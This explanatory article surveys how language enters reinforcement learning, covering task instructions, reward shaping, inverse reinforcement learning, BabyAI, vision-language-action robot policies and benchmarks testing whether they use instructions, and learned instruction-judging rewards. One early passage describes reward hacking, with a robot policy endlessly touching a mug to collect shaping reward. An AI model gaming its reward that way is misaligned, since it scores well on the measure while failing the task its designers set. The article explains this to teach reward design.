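# Language in reinforcement learning: specifying tasks, shaping rewards, inferring rewards and correcting behaviour

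## Reinforcement learning and the places where language enters it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions lead to the most reward over time. The agent may steer a robot arm, play a video game or write text. At each step it receives a reward in the form of a single number, and in the basic form of the method it has nothing else to learn from.

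People explain tasks to each other in sentences, and since the 1990s researchers have tried using sentences to give learning agents information that numbers alone convey poorly. A sentence can state the task, stand in for the reward, offer a hint, reveal what the speaker values, or describe what the agent did and where it went wrong. These uses are easy to confuse because they all begin with somebody saying something, but they affect different parts of the learning problem, so this section starts with those parts.

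### States, actions and reward

Researchers usually describe a task such as a kitchen robot putting a mug in the sink as a Markov decision process. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning Informed by Natural Language* (Luketina, Nardelli and colleagues, 2019) lists its five parts. The first two are a set of states (where the mug, the arm and the kettle are) and a set of actions (small movements of the arm and gripper). A transition function gives the probability of each next state, since a mug sometimes slips. A reward function assigns a number to each step, say 1 when the mug lands in the sink and 0 otherwise. The fifth part is the discount factor, explained below. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the robot got there. Real robots rarely see the whole state and instead have camera images and joint readings, which researchers call observations.

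A policy is the rule by which the agent picks its actions, today usually a neural network that takes in an observation and puts out a probability for each action. One attempt at the task leaves behind a trajectory, the sequence of observations and actions from start to finish. The quantity that training tries to make large is the expected return, where the return from time *t* onwards is

$$G_t = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{k}\, r_{t+k+1}$$

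Here *r* is the reward at each step and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ at 0.99, a robot gets a return of about 0.61 if it puts the mug in the sink on its 50th action, and about 0.14 if it needs 200 actions. Discounting therefore favours finishing sooner, even without an instruction to hurry.

Some learning algorithms use the return to adjust the policy directly, making actions from high-return trajectories more probable. Others estimate the value of each action in each state, which is the return the agent can expect after taking it, and then mostly pick the action with the highest value.

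### Where the numbers fall short

The mug reward above is sparse because almost every step earns zero. Suppose success takes ten correct choices in a row, with four options each time. An agent that chooses at random then succeeds about once in a million attempts, and until it does, it can't tell which failed attempts came close. Luketina and colleagues say that reinforcement learning needs millions or billions of interactions. Schoepp, Jafaripour and colleagues (2025), in *The Evolving Landscape of LLM- and VLM-Integrated Reinforcement Learning*, still list this inefficiency among the field's main problems, along with its reliance on rewards that people design by hand.

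An obvious remedy is reward shaping, which adds reward for progress, but it can easily spoil the task. If the robot receives 0.1 for every step on which it touches the mug, a policy that keeps touching the mug forever collects a return of 10, while delivering the mug to the sink adds at most 1. Scoring highly on the reward as written while failing at its purpose is called reward hacking. According to Roy (2024), in *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, many researchers never face this difficulty because they report results on benchmarks with ready-made reward functions. In a real application, the choice of reward can determine whether the project works.

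Demonstrations are one way to avoid this problem. A person guides the arm through the task a few hundred times, and the robot learns to copy. The simplest version, behaviour cloning, trains the robot to predict what the demonstrator did next from the observation. Most vision-language-action models, which are robot policies built on pretrained models of images and text, are first trained this way. *RL$^2$-VLA* (2026) describes a dataset of observations, actions and task instructions, and training that raises the probability the model gives to the demonstrated movements, given the observation and instruction. This objective contains no reward, but it already includes language in the form of the instruction.

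In *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) present behaviour cloning together with inverse reinforcement learning. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and looks for a policy, whereas inverse reinforcement learning starts with behaviour, assumes that it is good by some reward function, and looks for that function. A recovered reward can carry over to a kitchen with a different layout, where copied movements would miss the sink. However, many reward functions fit the same behaviour. A demonstrator who always carries the mug along the left side of the counter may be avoiding a wet patch on the right, or may do it out of habit. A reward of zero for everything fits any behaviour, because it makes all actions equally good. Algorithms therefore need further assumptions to choose among the candidates, and a sentence from the demonstrator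 could settle some of these cases.

Comparisons are another source of reward. A person looks at two outputs, such as two robot trajectories or two chatbot answers, and picks the better one. A neural network called the reward model learns to score outputs so that the gap between two scores predicts the person's choice. In the common version, a gap of 2 corresponds to an 88 per cent chance that the person prefers the higher-scored output. The agent then trains on those scores as its reward. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that, with unlimited comparison data, the learned reward function ranks all trajectories in the same order as the true one. The learned function can differ from the true one and still be good enough, as long as both give the same result for whatever the designers compute from them, such as the best policy. Real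 data are limited, however, and each comparison provides at most one bit. It doesn't record why the person preferred one output, even if they knew exactly what was wrong with the other.

### How a program takes in a sentence

Neural networks work on numbers, so text is converted into embeddings. An embedding is a vector, or list of numbers, that represents a word or passage. Embedding models learn from usage to place texts of similar meaning close together. Luketina and colleagues give the example of "scorpion" and "spider", which end up near each other because both appear around words like "venomous". For an agent, this closeness matters most when an instruction is phrased in an unfamiliar way. A robot trained only on "fetch the mug", with no other training on English, has no basis for treating "bring me the mug" as the same request.

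A language model learns the statistics of text from a very large corpus, in most current systems by repeatedly predicting the next word or word fragment. Because it can continue a text, it can answer questions, draft a plan or write program code. Vision-language models also handle images. Schoepp and colleagues describe one family that encodes images and texts separately into the same vector space, so that a photograph of a mug in a sink lies close to the words "a mug in a sink". This closeness is measured as a number, which can be used as a reward. Other vision-language models take an image and a question and reply in words.

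None of this by itself connects the word "mug" to the object on this counter. That connection requires grounding, which Luketina and colleagues define as learning the correspondence between language and features of the environment. A word may have to be linked to an object, a state, an action or a reward. A language model can learn from text alone that mugs go in sinks and are breakable, but this doesn't help a robot arm that cannot identify which white shape in its camera image is the mug. Vision-language models provide part of the link between words and objects. Linking "gently" to motor commands is harder, because photographs with captions contain little information about force.

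### Five sentences about one mug

Here are five things that somebody in the kitchen might say.

| Kind of sentence | Example | What it informs |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | "Put the mug in the sink." | The task: which outcome counts as success |
| Hint | "The mug is behind the kettle, so move the kettle first." | The search: which actions to try before any reward has arrived |
| Reward description | "A chipped mug is worse than a slow job." | The reward function: how to weigh one outcome against another |
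| Trajectory description | "The robot carried the mug to the draining board and let go." | The data: what a recorded attempt actually achieved |
| Correction | "You let go too early. Hold the mug until it is over the sink." | The behaviour in one attempt: what was wrong and what to change |

An instruction can enter training at two points. It can be an input to the policy, making it a language-conditioned policy, which Schoepp and colleagues write as a function from a state and an instruction to a probability for each action. Or it can be an input to the reward function, which scores how well the outcome matches the instruction. The robot needs one sentence in both cases, but in the second it still has to discover how to carry out the instruction.

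The reward description applies to plates and wine glasses as well as this mug, but it doesn't name an action, so the robot must work out that it should slow down near the tap. The trajectory description states what the robot did without evaluating it. The trip to the draining board was a failed attempt to reach the sink, but it is also a flawless example of "put the mug on the draining board", and some training methods use it as one. The correction is a criticism of the same trip, and a listener can't understand "too early" without knowing what the robot did.

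The same sentence can belong to more than one kind. "Hold the mug until it is over the sink" is a hint before the first attempt and a correction after a mug has broken. Whether hints and corrections differ in anything deeper than timing is a separate question.

### Tasks that need language and tasks that only profit from it

Luketina and colleagues drew the best-known division of the field, between language-conditional and language-assisted reinforcement learning. In the language-conditional kind, language is part of the task. The agent has to carry out an instruction, the reward depends on one, or the observations and actions are text, as in the 1980 adventure game *Zork*. In the language-assisted kind, the agent could in principle solve the task without language, but text makes learning easier. In their example, a video game with ladders, keys and skulls, the instruction "Go down the ladder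 and walk right immediately" falls under the first kind, and a note that a key opens doors of its own colour falls under the second.

A simple test is to remove the language and see whether a well-defined task remains. If the kitchen robot earns its reward for moving whichever object the user names, the task is undefined without the user's words. If the reward is always for putting the mug in the sink, the task is well defined without them, and the instruction "put the mug in the sink" only assists the robot. The category therefore depends more on the task than on the sentence. Luketina and colleagues say that the two categories overlap, since step-by-step instructions are often unnecessary for the underlying problem but still help by giving the policy a structure or generating extra reward along the way.

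The survey also distinguishes text about the task at hand, such as a game's manual, from general knowledge that comes with pretrained word representations. In 2019 most work was language-conditional and used text specific to the task. Programs generated much of this language by filling in templates with a small vocabulary, because human sentences were expensive to collect for agents that needed so many trials.

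Large language models have since changed where agents can get general knowledge, and newer surveys have changed their categories accordingly. *Survey on Large Language Model-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) repeats the 2019 division and adds four roles for the model: information processor, reward designer, decision-maker and generator. Schoepp and colleagues use three roles: agent, planner and reward. These schemes help an engineer decide where to use a language model, but they are less help in classifying what the input means. A model has the same role whether it writes reward code from "put the mug in the sink" or from "a chipped mug is worse than a slow job", although the first sentence sets a goal and the second expresses a value that holds across goals.

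### Advice-taking before 2005

The idea of talking to a reinforcement learner is much older than language models. Early papers used the word "advice" loosely for suggested actions, preferences between states and even explanations. In *Creating Advice-Taking Reinforcement Learners* (Maclin and Shavlik, 1996), an observer watched the agent and could make suggestions at any point in training, but had to write them in a simple programming language. Course slides from Kansas State University (2000) reproduce a sample for a video game, which tells the agent to move east and then north if an enemy is near to the west and an obstacle is near to the north. The system inserted such rules directly into the neural network that estimated the value of the agent's actions, and later experience could refine them. Good advice produced statistically significant gains in expected reward at whatever stage of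 training the observer gave it.

In *Guiding a Reinforcement Learner with Natural Language Advice*, Kuhlmann, Stone and colleagues (2004) wanted to replace the programming language with English. Their testbed was keepaway, a part of the RoboCup simulated soccer game. Three players try to keep the ball from two opponents on a 20-by-20-metre field and earn reward for every time step they hold on to it. One half of the project was a translator from English into CLang, the formal language RoboCup coaches use to address their teams. The researchers wrote English versions of 500 CLang statements, such as "No one pass to the goalie", and trained a system on nine tenths of the pairs at a time. On the sentences it had not seen, about a third of the translations were completely correct and most of the rest were mostly correct. This was a respectable result for 2004, but an unreliable basis for coaching,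 because a rule with one wrong player number can be worse than no rule.

The other half tested the advice itself, in CLang, without the translator. Whenever the condition of a rule held, the system added 2.0 to the estimated value of the recommended action, or subtracted 2.0 if the rule warned against it. The learner kept adjusting its own estimates all the while, so it could in effect unlearn bad advice. Each of four rules got five training runs, against five without advice:

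- Holding the ball when no opponent was within 8 metres led to consistently longer possession, though to the researchers' surprise the players learned no faster.
- Passing to a teammate in an undefended quarter of the field also improved play, again without speeding up learning.
- Passing along an open lane helped less.
- Avoiding passes along the edge of the field brought no consistent benefit.

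Combining rules usually worked less well than using one alone, perhaps because rules that recommended different actions cancelled each other out. Five runs per rule is a small sample, and the players had an artificial all-round view, so the system always judged the rules' conditions correctly. These rules are hints, in terms of the mug example. Kuhlmann and colleagues thought of them while watching the players' shortcomings in training, but they phrased each one as a standing rule that applied from the first step of a fresh run and did not mention any particular failed pass.

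## Instructions as part of what the agent sees

The simulated soccer players of 2004 had the same goal in every run, and advice changed only how they pursued it. An agent that must carry out different requests needs the request as an input. Researchers write this language-conditioned policy as π(a | o, ℓ), where *a* is the action, *o* the observation and ℓ the instruction. The kitchen robot may see the same camera image whether it is told "put the mug in the sink" or "put the mug on the draining board", so it can tell the two tasks apart only from the instruction.

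Training tries to maximise the expected return, averaged over instructions:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\ell \sim p(\ell)}\; \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi(\cdot \mid o,\, \ell)} \left[ \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^{t}\, r^{\ell}_{t+1} \right]$$

Here p(ℓ) is the distribution of instructions in training, τ is one trajectory of length *T*, and the reward is indexed by ℓ because the same movement can earn 1 under one instruction and 0 under another. If both mug instructions are equally common and the kitchen always looks the same, a robot that always goes to the sink gets half the attainable score. But if the mug is wet exactly when the robot is given the draining-board instruction, the robot can get the full score from the image alone, and using the words would not raise it.

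### A training loop with a hand-written checker

In *Reinforcement Learning for Mapping Instructions to Actions*, Branavan, Chen and colleagues (2009) trained a program on Windows troubleshooting guides and game tutorials. For each document, the learner built a sequence of actions, executed it, observed the reward and adjusted the weights of a fairly simple statistical model. Branavan and colleagues reported that this method could rival supervised learning with few or no documents in which a person had marked the correct actions.

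Chevalier-Boisvert, Bahdanau and colleagues (2018), in *BabyAI*, built a research platform around the same kind of loop. Their agent lives in a two-dimensional grid of rooms with balls, boxes, keys and doors. One round of reinforcement learning goes as follows:

1. The program draws a mission, which consists of a room layout and an instruction such as "go to the red ball".
2. At every step the agent receives the instruction and a view of the 7-by-7 cells in front of it, and its policy picks an action.
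3. A hand-written verifier checks whether the actions have fulfilled the instruction. Success after *n* steps earns 1 − 0.9*n*/*n*<sub>max</sub>, where *n*<sub>max</sub> is the step limit, and failure earns nothing.
4. After collecting 64 stretches of 40 steps, the learning algorithm makes actions with better-than-expected returns more probable and the others less so.

With a limit of 100 steps, an agent that finishes in 20 earns a reward of 0.82, and one that finishes on the last step earns 0.1. The researchers generated all instructions from a small grammar, which allows about 2.5 × 10<sup>19</sup> instructions and defines the meaning of every phrase. The verifier can therefore check exactly whether the agent has followed an instruction. For "go to a red door", it accepts any red door. Nobody can write such a verifier for most requests in a real kitchen, so other researchers train one.

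### Combining the words with the image

A policy network that follows written instructions has to combine pixels with words. Chaplot, Rajagopal and colleagues (2017) studied this problem in *Gated-Attention Architectures for Task-Oriented Language Grounding*, using rooms from the 3D game *Doom*. Each room held five objects, and the agent got an instruction such as "Go to the green torch". It received a positive reward for reaching the right object and a negative one for reaching any other.

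One part of their network turns the image into 64 feature maps. A feature map is a coarse grid of numbers that shows where in the image a certain visual pattern occurs. Another part reads the instruction and produces a vector. The usual approach at the time was concatenation, which means joining the two sets of numbers end to end and leaving later layers to find the connections. Gated attention multiplies them instead:

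$$M_{GA}(x_I, x_L) = M\big(h(x_L)\big) \odot x_I$$

The layer *h* converts the instruction vector *x<sub>L</sub>* into 64 numbers between 0 and 1, one for each feature map. *M* copies each number across the grid of its map, and ⊙ multiplies the result by the image features *x<sub>I</sub>* entry by entry. A number near 0 therefore switches its feature map off. If one map responds to green and another to pillar shapes, "Go to the green pillar" should leave both on and turn down the map for red. The gates learn from the reward like the rest of the network, without labels for the maps. After training, Chaplot and colleagues found one gate that opened for pillars and another for armour. No gate opened for the word "object", which fits every type of thing.

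The researchers trained on 55 instructions and kept back 15 with new combinations of attributes and objects. In the hardest setting, the agent and the objects start at random positions and the target may be out of view. The gated network still reached the right object in 83 per cent of episodes with familiar instructions and 73 per cent with new ones, while concatenation managed 24 and 12 per cent. Walking to one of the five objects at random would give 20 per cent. The two designs did equally well in the easiest setting, so the multiplication helped mainly when the agent had to search.

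The environment also picked a new set of wrong objects for every episode. "Go to the red object" could mean a torch in one room and a keycard in the next, and the agent couldn't work out the task from the picture alone, as it often can in later robot datasets.

### What it costs to learn the words

BabyAI measured how much training an agent needs before it succeeds in at least 99 per cent of missions. The agent learned either by imitating a hand-coded bot that solves every mission or by reinforcement learning from the verifier's reward. Its network started with no knowledge of English.

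| BabyAI level | The agent must | Demonstrations needed | Reinforcement learning episodes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoToRedBall | reach the red ball among other objects | 50,000–62,000 | 261,000–334,000 |
| GoToLocal | reach whichever object the instruction names | 149,000–193,000 | 903,000–1.11 million |
| PickupLoc | pick up an object, sometimes identified by its position | 204,000–241,000 | 1.45–1.64 million |
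| PutNextLocal | put one named object next to another | 245,000–323,000 | 2.19–2.73 million |

The first two rows allow a rough estimate of how much language adds to the data an agent needs. Both levels use a single room with distracting objects and take about five steps, but in GoToRedBall the target never changes. Having to read the target from the instruction roughly triples the data needed under either method. Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues concluded that training with a human teacher would be realistic only if agents needed less data by at least a factor of 1,000.

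They also tried training the agent on an easier level before GoTo, where the agent must find a named object somewhere in a maze. Learning GoTo from scratch took 341,000 to 409,000 demonstrations, compared with 183,000 to 216,000 after practice on GoToLocal. Practice in a maze with only one object to find raised the estimate to between 444,000 and 602,000. The two practice levels differ in more than language, but the result fits the idea that an agent doesn't learn words on levels it can solve without them.

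In *BabyAI 1.1*, Hui, Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues (2020) made three small changes to the agent's architecture, which reduced the number of reinforcement learning episodes needed by up to a factor of three. On the hardest level, the success rate of imitation learning rose from 77 to 90.4 per cent.

### Subtask names that choose the network

In *Modular Multitask Reinforcement Learning with Policy Sketches*, Andreas, Klein and Levine (2016) paired each task in a crafting game inspired by *Minecraft* with a sketch, a short sequence of subtask names. The sketches for making planks and making sticks both begin with "get wood" and continue at a crafting station. The agent isn't told what the names mean and receives reward only for the finished product.

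Each name has its own small neural network, or subpolicy. The subpolicy for "get wood" acts until it outputs a stop action, and then the next subpolicy in the sketch takes over. Because every task that includes "get wood" trains the same subpolicy, it learns what these tasks have in common, which is fetching wood. The researchers began with short sketches and moved on to longer ones, since an untrained agent would almost never reach the reward by chance in a task with four or five subtasks.

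This agent completed 89 per cent of the crafting tasks, compared with 49 per cent for a single network that received the whole sketch as an input. On two four-step tasks left out of training, the modular agent succeeded 77 per cent of the time and the single network 1 per cent. Both had the same information, but in the single network a sketch could serve as an arbitrary label for a memorised behaviour, while in the modular agent each name determined which part of the policy ran. The modular agent is limited to a fixed vocabulary. It has no subpolicy for "Fetch some timber", for example, so the method needs something else to translate sentences into its symbols.

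### From trial and error to imitation

Current robot policies start with much more knowledge of words. The pretrained part of a vision-language-action model has already connected "mug" with pictures of mugs, and developers add a component that produces movements. π<sub>0.5</sub>, a widely used model from Physical Intelligence, is a typical example. It combines an image encoder with 400 million parameters, a language model with 2.6 billion and a movement component, called the action expert, with 300 million (Wulff and Cangelosi, 2026, *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*). In training, the action expert receives a demonstrated movement mixed with random noise and learns which way to change the mixture to recover the movement. At run time, it starts from pure noise and gradually turns this into a short sequence of motor commands, guided by the image and the instruction.

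After this imitation training, some developers add a round of reinforcement learning, in which the robot tries the tasks itself and its successful attempts are used to adjust the policy. Vision-language-action models do very well by the usual measures. On LIBERO, a popular set of simulated tabletop tasks, π<sub>0.5</sub> succeeds more than nine times out of ten.

The demonstrations, however, contain far more visual information than language. Lin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *LA4VLA*, point out that one recording can hold thousands of image-action pairs but usually has a single instruction. Within the network, image tokens outnumber text tokens by a factor of ten to a hundred. They argue that this imbalance leads the policy to associate movements strongly with images and only weakly with words.

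### Scenes that make the instruction redundant

The most direct way to test whether a benchmark requires language is to remove the instructions. In *LangForce*, Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a vision-language-action model with the instructions masked and compared it with one that received them, using 24 tasks from the simulated kitchen RoboCasa and the four parts of LIBERO.

| Tasks | Success without instructions | Success with instructions |
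|---|---|---|
| RoboCasa, 24 tasks | 44.6% | 47.8% |
| LIBERO Object | 99.6% | 98.8% |
| LIBERO Spatial | 90.2% | 97.8% |
| LIBERO Long | 86.0% | 92.0% |
| LIBERO Goal | 9.8% | 97.4% |

This happens because operators collecting robot data set up a scene, perform one task there many times and then move on to another scene. If every scene with a cabinet comes with the instruction "open the cabinet", a policy can infer the instruction from the image. LIBERO Goal is the exception, because its ten tasks share one scene. A policy that guesses among them should succeed about once in ten attempts, and the model without instructions succeeded at almost exactly that rate.

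Lian and colleagues put this in terms of information theory. Write *v* for the image, ℓ for the instruction and *a* for the action. Then

$$I(\ell; a \mid v) \le H(\ell \mid v)$$

The left-hand side measures how much information the instruction and action share beyond what the image shows. The right-hand side is the uncertainty about the instruction that remains after seeing the image. With one task per scene, the right-hand side is zero, so the left-hand side must be zero too. Such demonstrations therefore contain no evidence about how actions should depend on words, however many a developer collects.

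Reinforcement learning alone doesn't fix this, because in a scene with only one task, a policy that ignores the sentence earns the same reward as one that uses it.

The comparison in the table shows only that a policy *can* pass most of these tests without language. A policy trained with instructions may still use them, and on LIBERO Goal it clearly does. Lin and colleagues tested a trained policy more directly. They taught a model short movements such as "lower the object downward toward the target", then kept the instruction fixed and changed the image. With the matching image, the arm moved in the instructed direction in 98 of 100 cases. Without an image, it did so in 63. With an image from a recording of the opposite movement, it did so in only 35, fewer than the 50 expected by chance, so the model usually followed the image when it conflicted with the instruction.

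### New instructions in familiar scenes

In *LangGap*, Hou and Zhao (2026) wrote 59 new instructions for the unchanged LIBERO scenes and checked in the simulator that each was physically possible. The robot might have to pick up the ramekin instead of the bowl, or put the bowl on the stove instead of on the plate. π<sub>0.5</sub> succeeded in 93.8 per cent of attempts at the 40 original tasks and 21.4 per cent at the new ones. The model succeeded in 29.3 per cent of attempts when the new instruction changed which object to pick up, and in none of the 260 attempts, over 13 tasks, when it changed where to put the object.

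A robot can score zero on a new task for reasons unrelated to language, for instance because it has never practised the movement. Guo, Xie and colleagues (2026) designed the benchmark in *RoboFollow* to separate these causes. They trained nine policies on scenes that each allowed between 4 and 16 tasks, so the policies needed the instruction during training too. By their measure, the image leaves 3.78 bits of uncertainty about the task, compared with 0.88 bits in LIBERO, where nearly all of it comes from the Goal part. They kept the test movements within what the demonstrations had covered, and scored intent (whether the robot went for the right object or place) separately from execution.

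In the scene about spatial relations, such as "to the left of", π<sub>0.5</sub> had an intent score of 99.1 per cent under training conditions and 16 per cent with an empty instruction. The instruction therefore had a large effect, as expected after training in ambiguous scenes. But when the researchers swapped the positions of the objects and kept the instruction, the score fell to 45.5 per cent. The score of its predecessor, π<sub>0</sub>, fell from 98.2 per cent to zero, which suggests that it had learned to associate each instruction with a position on the table. In another scene, where π<sub>0.5</sub> had to combine properties like colour and size, it scored 100 per cent on trained instructions and 32.4 per cent on new combinations of the same words.

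Averaged over all scenes and difficulty levels, π<sub>0.5</sub> scored 55.7 per cent with instructions and 12.3 per cent with empty ones. Such a policy does use language, but as a label that selects one of the behaviours it has practised, much as the single network used its sketch. A small trial on a real robot supported this, with 20 successes in 40 attempts at trained instructions and 6 in 40 at new ones for the same objects, although the new instructions may also have been harder.

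In an October 2026 study, Wulff and Cangelosi used activation patching to examine π<sub>0.5</sub> and NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7. The method runs a network once with the correct instruction and once with a corrupted one, and stores the activations of both runs. It then repeats the corrupted run, replacing one layer's activations with those from the correct run. If the predicted movement changes a lot, that layer carries information from the instruction that affects the movement. Wulff and Cangelosi applied this method and a faster approximation to 10,000 moments from LIBERO's ten long tasks.

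Both models reacted strongly to an empty instruction and to reversed directions, such as "right" in place of "left". They reacted weakly to synonyms, which is desirable, but also to the names of objects that weren't in the scene. In GR00T N1.7, replacing a noun with the name of a random absent object had almost the same effect as replacing it with a synonym. This is less surprising given the tasks. Lian and colleagues' model solved 86 per cent of attempts in LIBERO Long without any instruction, and a noun there adds little information beyond what the image shows.

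The detailed results for π<sub>0.5</sub> are uncertain. The fast approximation agreed closely with real patching for GR00T N1.7 (a correlation of 0.95) but hardly at all for π<sub>0.5</sub> (0.09), and for reversed directions the two methods gave effects of opposite sign. Wulff and Cangelosi also compared all predictions with the original demonstration and didn't let the robot act on them, so they can tell that a word influences the movement but not whether it does so correctly.

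### Rewording the same instruction

Rephrasing an instruction can make robot policies fail much more often, so they must make some use of the sentence. In *Grounded Semantic Re-Binding for Robust Instruction Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Yin and Zhang (2026) trained policies on LIBERO Goal and tested them on 4,092 episodes of the same tasks with reworded instructions. Success fell from 98.2 to 46.8 per cent for VLA-Adapter, from 72 to 4.5 per cent for the compact SmolVLA, and from 93 to 73.6 per cent for π<sub>0.5</sub>.

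These policies had learned in the one part of LIBERO where the image doesn't show which task to do, so they had to rely on the wording, and they took it too literally. But they didn't lose the meaning of a rephrased instruction. Yin and Zhang compared the movements it produced with those for each of the ten original instructions. For VLA-Adapter, the closest match was the right task in 67.5 per cent of cases, compared with 10 per cent by chance. They then ran the robot on a rephrased instruction but replaced the language features just before the last block of the action network with those of the original wording. Success rose from 60 to 96 per cent. The model still had the information about which task to do, but the part that generates movements didn't work well with slightly unfamiliar features.

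These experiments explain why some studies find that language hardly matters, while others find that a synonym can make the policy fail. The result depends on whether the policy needed the instruction to complete the task in the training scenes. If it did, the policy responds to the instruction, but often to its wording or to the location it referred to during training.

### Attempts at a remedy

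To help agents handle reworded instructions, Yin and Zhang use a separate text model, which stays unchanged during training, to encode the instruction without seeing the image. A new action network learns from scratch to use this encoding. On rephrased instructions, success rose from 46.8 to 70.9 per cent for VLA-Adapter and from 4.5 to 49.1 per cent for SmolVLA. π<sub>0.5</sub> gained only two percentage points on rephrased instructions and lost two on the original wording. When the researchers put the instruction for a different task into the main language input of this version of π<sub>0.5</sub>, success fell from 75.6 to 2.9 per cent, so the words do control what it does. The method makes performance on familiar tasks more robust to new phrasing, but these tests don't show whether it helps with new tasks.

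Lin and colleagues tried to strengthen the link between words and movements by removing the images for part of the training. They cut existing demonstrations into 33,000 short segments, gave each a description such as moving left or lifting, and trained a model to predict the movement from the description and the arm's position. Mixing this data with ordinary demonstrations raised average success on real-robot tasks to 83.3 per cent, 45 points above the same model without pretraining. The gain on LIBERO was 3.4 points. These scores measure overall success, so some of the improvement may come from better motor skills.

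Lian and colleagues' method, LangForce, changes the training objective so that it favours actions from which one could recover the instruction better than from the image alone:

$$\log \pi(a \mid v, \ell) - \log q(a \mid v)$$

Here *q* is a policy given only the image. By Bayes' rule, the difference equals how much the instruction's log-probability rises from knowing the action as well as the image. If the instruction adds nothing, the two policies agree and the difference is zero. The researchers train both policies with one shared network and add an approximation of this quantity to the usual imitation objective. On SimplerEnv, which tests policies in simulated scenes that look different from their training data, the success rate rose from 55.2 to 66.5 per cent.

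That gain didn't carry over to RoboFollow. In the scene about object properties, LangForce and the standard version of the same model both had an intent score of 6.3 per cent after Guo and colleagues swapped the objects. When the layouts and word combinations were both new, LangForce scored zero and the standard version 14.8 per cent. The robot policies built on a better vision-language model also did worse than π<sub>0.5</sub>. The vision-language model underlying both versions answered 19 of 20 questions about the scene correctly before robot training, while the one in π<sub>0.5</sub> answered 3 correctly after robot training.

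More varied data is the obvious alternative, but the early results are mixed. Hou and Zhao could train π<sub>0.5</sub> to do a single new task 90 per cent of the time. When they trained it on five new tasks in familiar scenes and one original task, it succeeded on the new ones 28 per cent of the time, and adding the other 39 original tasks reduced this to 4 per cent. Guo and colleagues found that training with five wordings per task instead of one raised the intent score with swapped objects from 72.8 to 79 per cent, but did not help with new combinations of words. Doubling the number of demonstrations did not change the gap between trained and recombined instructions. They haven't yet tested more varied layouts during training, which the *Doom* agents of 2017 had in every episode.

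## Rewards that judge whether an instruction was carried out

Hand-written checkers like BabyAI's become impractical when instructions aren't limited to a small grammar. In *Learning to Understand Goal Specifications by Modelling Reward*, Bahdanau, Hill and colleagues (2018) give the example "build an L-like shape from red blocks". The L can be anywhere and face any direction, and blue blocks may be scattered around it, so a checker must accept a vast number of arrangements and reject all others. Even for "above", the programmer must decide whether a block in the top right corner is above one in the bottom left.

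A language-conditioned reward is a learned function that scores how well a state or trajectory matches an instruction. Researchers have obtained such functions from demonstrations, examples of finished tasks, and models pretrained on captioned images.

### Rewards inferred from demonstrations

When each demonstration comes with a command, inverse reinforcement learning can also work out which words go with which reward. MacGlashan, Babes-Vroman and colleagues (2014), in *Translating English to Reward Functions*, trained a system on such pairs. *Training an Agent to Ground Commands with Reward and Punishment* describes its parts. A task consists of a reward function and a condition for stopping, a statistical translation model links the task to English words, and the optimal policy for the task produces the behaviour. In outline, the probability of seeing command ℓ together with demonstration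 τ is

$$p(\ell, \tau) = \sum_{R} p(R)\; p(\ell \mid R)\; p(\tau \mid R)$$

The sum runs over candidate reward functions *R*, which nobody observes directly. If a demonstrator carries a mug past the draining board and into the sink, that path is likely under a reward for "mug in sink" but not under one for "mug on draining board". Training therefore strengthens the link between the word "sink" and the "mug in sink" reward. In the follow-up, *Grounding English Commands to Reward Functions*, MacGlashan, Babes-Vroman and colleagues (2015) transferred the learned commands to new environments and to a robot with a different set of actions.

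Fu, Korattikara and colleagues (2019), in *From Language to Goals*, replaced the translation model with a deep neural network that computes the reward from images and a command. According to Luketina and colleagues, they used maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which assumes that demonstrators choose better trajectories exponentially more often:

$$p(\tau \mid \ell) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_t r(s_t, a_t, \ell)\Big)$$

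Training adjusts *r* until the demonstrated trajectories become likely compared with the alternatives. The learned rewards carried over to new tasks and environments, while a language-conditioned policy trained directly on the same problem performed poorly. This advantage isn't guaranteed, because if the sink is on the left in every demonstration, a reward network can learn "left" instead of "sink" as easily as a policy can.

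More varied pairs of text and behaviour reduce that risk. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Goals* (Zhou and Small, 2020) trained a model to generate new goals for existing trajectories, and learned a policy and a reward function together. The method beat several alternatives by a wide margin on Room-2-Room, a dataset of instructions that an agent follows using images.

### A discriminator trained against the policy

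Demonstrations are expensive, and a picture of the finished task may be enough to show what an instruction means. Bahdanau and colleagues built their method, AGILE, on such pictures. It trains a policy together with a discriminator *D*(*s*, ℓ), a network that estimates the probability that state *s* fulfils instruction ℓ. The loop runs as follows:

1. The policy receives an instruction and acts in a small grid world of coloured blocks.
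2. Each state with *D* above 0.5 earns a reward of 1, and every other state earns 0.
3. The program stores the visited states in a buffer, together with the instruction.
4. The discriminator trains on two kinds of examples. It learns to give high values to goal states from a fixed dataset and low values to states from the buffer.
5. The policy trains on the rewards, and the loop starts again.

Written as a loss to minimise, with 𝒟 for the dataset and ℬ for the buffer, step 4 is

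$$L_D = \mathbb{E}_{(s,\ell)\sim\mathcal{B}}\big[-\log(1 - D(s,\ell))\big] + \mathbb{E}_{(s,\ell)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[-\log D(s,\ell)\big]$$

The loss treats everything the agent does as a failure. This is nearly true at the start, but as the policy improves, the buffer fills with real successes and the discriminator learns to reject them. Its accuracy drops and the policy gets worse. To prevent this, Bahdanau and colleagues rank the buffer by the discriminator's score and discard the top part as probable successes. They got the best results by keeping only the lowest-scoring 25 per cent as negative examples. When they kept more, the policy learned faster at first but deteriorated after 100 to 200 million steps. Keeping too few examples removes the near misses, which are the most informative failures.

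The agent succeeded in 99.5 per cent of episodes on 990 instructions about spatial relations, such as putting a red circle directly north of a blue square. It did equally well on instructions it had not seen in training. It needed more than 100,000 examples of goal states to perform at its best, and with 8,000 it succeeded about 60 per cent of the time.

A second task used 36 instructions for building shapes like the L, and 390 million states would satisfy them. The researchers judged 200 final states themselves instead of writing a checker. The agent built the right shape in 92 per cent of the episodes with four blocks but only 24 per cent of those with eight, where blocks of the wrong colour often got in its way.

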